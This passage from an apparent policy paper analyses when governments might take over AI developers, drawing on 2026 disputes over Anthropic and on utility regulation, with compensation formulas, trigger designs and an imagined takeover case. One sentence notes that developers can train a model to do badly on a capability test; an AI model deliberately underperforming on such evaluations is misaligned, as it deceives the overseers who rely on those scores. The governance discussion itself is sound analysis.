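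On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with leading developers (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The vice president presented them as an alternative to regulation. On 3 December officials met six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI (The News International, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026). They set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals, and the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

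### Shares and nationalisation

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. The effect on investment would depend on what the government paid for the shares. Existing shareholders would lose little if it paid the market price, but they would lose half their investment if it paid nothing. An investor who saw a 5 percent chance each year of losing half this way would want about 2.5 percentage points more in annual return.

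Members of the administration have also talked about taking equity in AI companies, as the government has done in chipmaking. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of Intel, using $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to the company, mostly as grants for new factories. Intel had to give up shares to receive money the government had promised it. This was a mild form of hold-up, though Intel badly needed the money and may have welcomed the government as a shareholder.

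A public stake in an AI developer could protect its other investors, because the state would lose money by damaging the company, much as Chilean pension savers would have lost money from a cut in Endesa's profits. But the state would also regulate the developer's rivals, and the stake would give it a reason to treat them harshly.

The case for nationalisation rests mainly on security. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would bring the most advanced work into a national project because private companies could not protect the systems from foreign spies. Critics worry that a single project would give too much power to whoever controlled it and leave no rival company to turn to. Nationalisation could also remove the outside money that pays for the research, unless the government replaced it.

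### What developers would accept

Developers have proposed some government powers themselves. Days before the June letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model when an outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. He also wanted mandatory testing and audits, and protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. OpenAI has also published a blueprint for federal oversight.

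Like a conditional takeover regime, Amodei's proposal has a trigger and an outside assessor, but the company would keep its models, staff and other business. The state would also gain less by acting early, because it could block a model but not use it. A government could still abuse the power to hurt a company, since the company would earn nothing from a blocked model.

Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that regulation should never come from the industry. His worry is reasonable, since large developers can afford audits that would burden a newcomer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objected to making a model's release the main checkpoint, because companies in a hurry to launch would press officials to rush. She suggested examining each company's most capable models every quarter, whether or not it planned to release them.

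### Emergency or habit

The table compares the measures of 2026 by Levy and Spiller's three restraints, with a column for each.

| Measure | What limited officials' choices | Who could change or withdraw it | Who could enforce the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain law | A broad definition of risk | The Pentagon | The appeals court in Washington, after the exclusion |
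| Designation under the older purchasing law | A narrower definition | The Pentagon | The federal court in California, which set it aside |
| Export-control letter | Contested limits on what counts as an export | The Commerce Department, by another letter | Courts, mainly through constitutional claims |
| Review before release | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework | The president, by another order | Nobody |

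Only the two designations faced a serious test in court, and they also depended most on a definition written by Congress. The review and the export letter relied much more on officials' judgment.

Officials arguably faced a real emergency. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's best product. If Fable really could help people break into computer systems, waiting months for a public consultation would have been reckless, and Congress had not provided a better tool. The government lifted the controls in less than three weeks and never took shares or replaced managers. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

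Other facts suggest that officials faced few limits. The government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with similar abilities. Hegseth celebrated the export letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which made a decision about cybersecurity look like part of an older dispute. The letter could also have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from accessing the models they would have needed to repair.

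Both explanations probably hold for June, but the emergency does not explain the secrecy afterwards. The administration may have good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, since publishing it could help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to rules about who decides, how long a review can last or how a company can appeal. The administration had months to publish those rules after Fable returned to the market.

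The evidence comes from one administration and mostly concerns one company, so it can't show how a future government would use a takeover law. The conflict also hadn't frightened investors away from the whole industry. In early July Chatham House called the policy changes bad for investors, but also noted that two of the country's most powerful technology companies were close to going public. Investors may have thought the profits large enough to justify the risk, or expected the government to avoid damaging companies it needed to compete with China.

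Concern for the industry probably helped end the export ban. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in American AI as a whole, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A utility has the same protection while its city still needs new mains. That protection would be weakest if officials believed that a developer had already built the decisive system. A takeover would then be most tempting, and officials would worry much less about who would pay for the next system.

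## Rules that could keep an AI takeover power from being used early

A law that lets a government take over an AI developer under set conditions could borrow tested provisions from utility law, such as court orders, cure periods and payment formulas. Some of these provisions suit AI poorly, because an AI developer's assets and dangers are unlike a water company's.

### How an AI developer differs from a water company

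Chips and models lose value much faster than pipes, which gives a government less reason to force prices down. If equipment in the earlier worked example of Bouvard and Jullien's model loses 25 percent of its capacity a year instead of 5, the break-even price is 38, and keeping that price is worth 24,025 to customers. Cutting it to the running cost of 5 is worth only 14,535, because half the equipment is gone in less than three years. A government that wants good AI for longer than that needs the developer to keep investing. But rapid obsolescence makes a wrongful takeover harder to undo. If a court returned the company after six months, its chips would be worth about 12 percent less and rivals would probably have overtaken its models.

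The ability of staff to resign also protects the developer from a state takeover. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes bringing pay into line with the civil service and letting dissatisfied employees go elsewhere. A state that did this might lose those employees and be left with data centres and an outdated model. This protection will weaken as developers automate their own research.

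The security motive makes hold-up less likely before elections but more likely when officials fear an attack. A takeover doesn't lower voters' monthly bills, so ministers have less reason to attempt one before every election. However, a takeover is harder to deter than a price cut. Economists can estimate how much a regulator gains by cutting prices, and a large enough penalty removes the temptation, but no penalty is sure to deter officials who believe they are preventing an attack.

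Secret evidence makes hold-up worse, because investors cannot punish a broken promise they cannot detect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the June order itself. Anthropic said it had not received specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

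Hold-up is also worse when delay is dangerous. Officials can usually spend a few weeks arguing about a water company's finances without interrupting the water supply. They may not have that long when the dispute involves a model that can break into computer systems, and every safeguard that takes time gives them both an honest reason and an excuse to skip it.

An AI developer therefore has less reason than a utility to fear that regulators will gradually force down its prices, and more reason to fear a sudden government takeover based on evidence it has not seen.

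### What compensation does to the required price

Suppose the state pays the owners a share φ (phi) of the remaining capital cost when it takes over, which means φC for each unit of equipment still working. The owners then risk losing only (1 − φ)C per unit, and the break-even price becomes

c + (r + δ + λ(1 − φ))C.

This is an illustration. Bouvard and Jullien's formula does not include compensation. Nobody has measured λ for AI developers, although Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) reported that investors now had to consider government intervention.

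With C = 100, c = 5, r = 8 percent, δ = 5 percent and λ = 0.10, the company needs a price of 28 if it expects no compensation. With compensation at φ = 0.8 it needs 20, not much more than the 18 it would need without risk. For equipment that loses 25 percent a year, an uncompensated λ of 0.10 raises the required price from 38 to 48. The premium is 10 in both cases, but it raises the required price by 56 percent for the durable equipment and only 26 percent for the equipment that depreciates faster.

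Late payment weakens the effect. If the state pays the 80 five years after the takeover, without interest, the money is worth about 54 to the owners on the day they lose control, and the required price rises from 20 to 22.6.

Full compensation would remove the premium entirely, but it would also make some owners welcome a takeover. If chips that cost 100 would now sell for only 40, a payment of 80 would give their owners twice what they could get by selling. A failing developer would then have little reason to avoid triggering a takeover.

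### A trigger that someone can measure

A water company's inability to pay its debts is a fairly good trigger for a takeover because accountants can check it, although Railtrack's case showed that ministers can help cause it. For AI, computing power is the easiest thing to measure. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an American advocacy group, would cover developers that have used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But it uses these figures only to decide which companies to regulate, and it warns that later models may match today's best with less computing. A takeover trigger therefore has to depend on what a model can do.

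Measuring that is much harder. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation clause by clause and found that it never defines "severe risk", although several of its main duties depend on the term. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model, or AI that speeds up its own development. Khan compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

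Companies' own rules have had the same weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that the companies' thresholds for dangerous abilities were often vague. Elon Musk's xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores at which it would act. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a wide gap between the level of ability that staff must report and the level that stops work, so that people learn of a danger before the day they have to act.

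A takeover law could name the test, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the score that would trigger a takeover. It could also require proof that the developer had failed to contain the danger, so that a careful company could avoid a takeover. These rules would stop officials from treating a general worry about AI as a trigger. Officials could still get round them by giving the model better tools until it reached that score, or by relying on a phrase such as "or equivalent capability". Developers can also cheat by training a model to do badly on the test.

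### Who decides that the trigger has occurred

In Britain, two rules have kept the final decision away from the official who wants a change. The telephone regulator needed a separate commission's support to change BT's licence without BT's consent, and a minister needs a judge's approval to put a water company into special administration.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under the older purchasing law broke a rule of this kind. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it instead while negotiating Anthropic's contract. His four-page memo came three days after Hegseth announced the designation. The day after Hegseth made the designation formal,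 Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

A certifier should therefore have no contract to negotiate with the company and no shares in it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once without firm internal barriers, and suggests putting any public stake in a separate fund with little or no voting power. Kalash mainly worries that a state with shares would go easy on the company, but the same conflict of interest could also lead the state to decide that a takeover trigger had been met so that it could acquire the rest of the company.

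OpenAI would have private assessors do much of the checking. Khan points out that with only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry. The team would need its own experts, though, because OpenAI's plan has the government develop its tests with the companies it will measure.

Officials can get round an independent certifier by appointing a loyal head, cutting its budget or moving its work elsewhere. Michael explained that reorganisations had given his office the job of assessing AI risks. The court replied that nobody had changed the regulation. A certifier's role is therefore safer if the statute itself names the office.

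### Notice and a chance to fix the fault

British concession contracts give a company 20 working days to correct a fault or propose a timetable for doing so. This prevents takeovers over problems the company could have solved and gives it a chance to correct officials' mistakes.

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government later dropped the memo's argument and relied on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. The appeals court in Washington took that risk seriously, so notice might not have changed the outcome, though it would at least have made the government give its better reason first.

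The California court held that, unless the government shows real urgency, it must warn a company before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and consider a written reply. Officials in a hurry will claim urgency or give too little notice to be useful, like the 90 minutes given in June. They may also fear that a warned developer will send copies of its model abroad. An order freezing the model in place under an outside custodian would address most of that concern without changing who runs the company.

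### A court within days

ARI's blueprint has the most detailed timetable. A senior official in an office named by law could order a developer to halt work or withdraw a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and would then stay in force for a fixed period while the court considered the request. The court could uphold the order only if it had substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

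American courts have not been that quick. Anthropic waited 17 days for its temporary block in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges in Washington accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", but left the designation in force and set a hearing for 19 May. They ruled almost seven months after the designation. Without the fixed period in ARI's plan, the government would win by default when a court is slow.

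ARI designed its timetable for halts. A takeover is harder to reverse than a halt, so it should require a court order before it begins, with a halt in force until the court rules.

Someone also has to argue against the government, which nobody did at Railtrack's hearing. If the evidence is secret, the court can appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue the company's side, as British courts do in some national security cases. These lawyers usually cannot discuss the secret material with the people they represent, which is a serious handicap when the dispute is about how a model works. Officials might also issue a new order each time one lapsed, so the law should require new facts for each new order.

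### A payment fixed in advance

The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that Senator Sanders's plan to take half of AI companies' stock would probably violate the constitutional ban on taking property without just compensation. If so, owners already have some protection. But the Constitution doesn't say how to calculate compensation, and payment can take years (Glendale Federal waited fifteen).

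British concession contracts set the payment for each way the contract can end, so the state cannot take a company first and argue about its value later. For an AI developer, the difficulty is choosing how to measure that value. Suppose a company has $20 billion of remaining capital cost and a market value of $60 billion. If the law set payment at 80 percent of remaining cost, the state could take a $60 billion company for $16 billion, which would give it a strong reason to act early. Paying market value would be a better deterrent, but the share price falls as soon as investors fear a takeover. The law could therefore use the average price over the six months before any official first raised the possibility.

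If misconduct reduces the payment, officials could still save money by blaming the company. They could also use other powers to damage the business long before mentioning a takeover. Requiring the government to deposit the money before it takes control would at least prevent long delays in payment, and would make the responsible minister find the money in the current budget.

### Changing the rules and giving the company back

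Any test of AI will need frequent revision, so the law cannot fix it permanently. BT's licence suggests a compromise in which one body proposes a change and another must agree. Khan adds that an agency changing binding rules should publish its proposals, hear objections and give reasons. OpenAI's plan requires none of these steps. The law could also apply changes that widen the trigger only to models that developers have not begun to train. Officials can avoid all these safeguards by calling a change an "interpretation" of the existing test.

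As *Winstar* showed, a contract would protect a developer better than a statute if it promised payment whenever the government widened the trigger or acted before the trigger was met. The Miami Herald reported that, days after the June letter, Anthropic and the government were drafting a joint framework for deciding when Washington may intervene. That framework could become such a contract, but Anthropic is in a poor position to demand one from officials who have just forced its best models offline.

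Special administration is temporary, and a British authority that steps into a concession must say for how long. A takeover law could likewise return control after, say, 90 days unless the certifier found that the danger remained and a court agreed. ARI would end its whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Expiry dates prevent a temporary power from becoming permanent through neglect, though legislatures often renew such powers without much debate.

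A state that takes over an AI developer and later returns it can keep a copy of its model, which it could not do with a water network. The law would have to forbid keeping a copy, let an outside inspector check, and set a price for any copy the state kept. Even then, officials could learn enough about the developer's methods to help a rival or a government laboratory. If the best researchers had left in the meantime, the owners would also get back much less than they lost.

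### The same result under another law

All these safeguards fail if officials can get what they want under a different statute. The California judge found one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic arbitrary, but the appeals court in Washington later rejected the same objection to the other, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA complains that the Washington ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk. A technology industry association like CCIA would be expected to object, but a wider definition does give officials more discretion.

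The Defense Production Act is probably the broadest alternative. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a president might use it to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power. Together these measures could have much the same effect as nationalisation, although lawyers dispute whether the act permits them. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have kept expanding what counts as national defence under the act.

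Officials can influence developers without using these powers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) sees the threat of immediate export controls behind the voluntary review of new models. A developer that fears those controls may let officials control its releases without anyone making a decision that a court could review.

A takeover law could address this by allowing the government to take control of a developer only under that law's terms. It could also require the same court review and payment whenever an order under another law lets officials run the company or keeps its main product off the market for more than, say, ten days. The government could still buy AI from other companies. The California judge made a similar distinction, accepting that the Pentagon could choose its supplier but not that it could bar every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

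Such a clause would have drawbacks. Judges would have to decide which orders amount to a takeover, and arbitrators have struggled with a similar question in cases of indirect expropriation. Officials might also hesitate to use export controls against a real danger if a ten-day order could cost billions. The clause also wouldn't address a private threat that the company never reports.

### An imagined early takeover

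Suppose a law lets the state take over a developer if its model scores at least 80 percent on a named hacking test in three separate runs and the company has failed to secure the model. The company must report any score of at least 65 percent. An invented company, Alder, trains a model that scores 71, 74 and 69 percent.

The security minister wants to take over now. The minister expects the model to pass 80 with a few more weeks of training, fears that foreign spies will steal it first, and would also like the armed forces to have it. If the law's only test were "severe risk", the minister could sign an order that afternoon.

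Here the minister has to ask the certifier, which refuses because no score has reached 80. It does confirm that Alder has passed the reporting level and gives the company 20 working days to strengthen its security. The minister then uses the emergency power to halt further training and asks a court for control of the company. The government's lawyers produce a secret report in which government testers, using better tools, got a score of 83.

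This is the judge's hardest moment, because the report may be right. The cleared lawyer acting for Alder points out that the law specifies the tools, that the testers made only one run, and that nobody has shown Alder's security is inadequate. The judge refuses the takeover but extends the halt for 14 days so the certifier can investigate.

The minister next considers an export order that would bar Alder's foreign staff and customers. Lawyers advise that after ten days the order would count as a takeover and require a deposit of Alder's $60 billion market value. The finance minister refuses to provide the money. The certifier then reports a serious gap in Alder's security, and the company closes it within a week.

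The safeguards work in this version, but spies could have copied the model during the 14 days, through the gap that nobody had yet found. An immediate takeover might have prevented the theft, and the rules would have caused real harm while working as the drafters intended. The formal procedure would also have given Alder very little protection if the minister had appointed the certifier, or had telephoned Alder's chief executive and mentioned the export order.

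### False alarms and late action

A test that catches more dangerous models will usually flag more safe ones too. Suppose officials review 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It flags 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false. If a second, independent test with the same error rates must confirm each alarm, the false alarms fall to two or three, but the number of dangerous models missed rises from two to about four. Real tests would often be wrong for the same reasons, so the second would be less useful than this example suggests.

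Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a real danger is 99 times as harmful as a needless takeover, officials should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 percent. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that AI development on its present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. On that view, almost any suspicion would justify stopping a developer, and a rule that made officials wait for three test results would look reckless.

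This is a good argument for stopping quickly, but a much weaker one for a takeover. Barnett and Scher want governments to build in advance the means to halt dangerous AI work. They also rate a national project run by the US government as carrying a high risk of both war and losing control of AI. A state that seizes a dangerous model and keeps developing it does not remove the danger.

The law can therefore set a low bar for a short halt and a high one for a takeover, because a developer would lose some sales in a mistaken three-day halt but might lose its staff and its lead in a mistaken takeover. The halt would have to cover training and internal use as well as public release, as ARI's does, because a model can cause harm before any customer sees it. A halt would not help if the danger came from the owners, for instance if they kept running a model in defiance of the order. A takeover is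 most justified in that case, and defiance is easier to prove than a model's future abilities.

### Can a legislature bind itself in an emergency?

A sceptic would reply that none of these safeguards would work in a real emergency. The legislature could repeal them in a day, since no statute can stop a later one from replacing it. Judges would defer to the officials who hold the secret information, and voters would want something done.

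That is right as a matter of law, but emergency powers have sometimes been limited in practice. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, mainly because Congress had not authorised the seizure, and he returned the mills. This protection depended on Congress, which could have passed a law allowing the seizure but chose not to.

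Safeguards are more useful when officials claim an emergency that does not exist. The officials must persuade a certifier and a judge, or publicly ask the legislature for a new law, and some will give up. If this reduced λ from 0.10 to 0.03 in the earlier illustration, the required price would fall from 28 to 21 without compensation, and to 18.6 with 80 percent compensation. A contractual duty to pay can also survive a change in the law, as it did in *Winstar*.

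The rules are more likely to last if they allow for dangers nobody foresaw. If the only lawful trigger is a score on a hacking test, and a model instead helps someone design a disease, officials will act anyway and courts will probably let them. Each exception makes the next one easier. A power to halt any model for 72 hours, even for reasons the law doesn't list, would let officials respond to the start of such a crisis without breaking the law that protects the company from a takeover.
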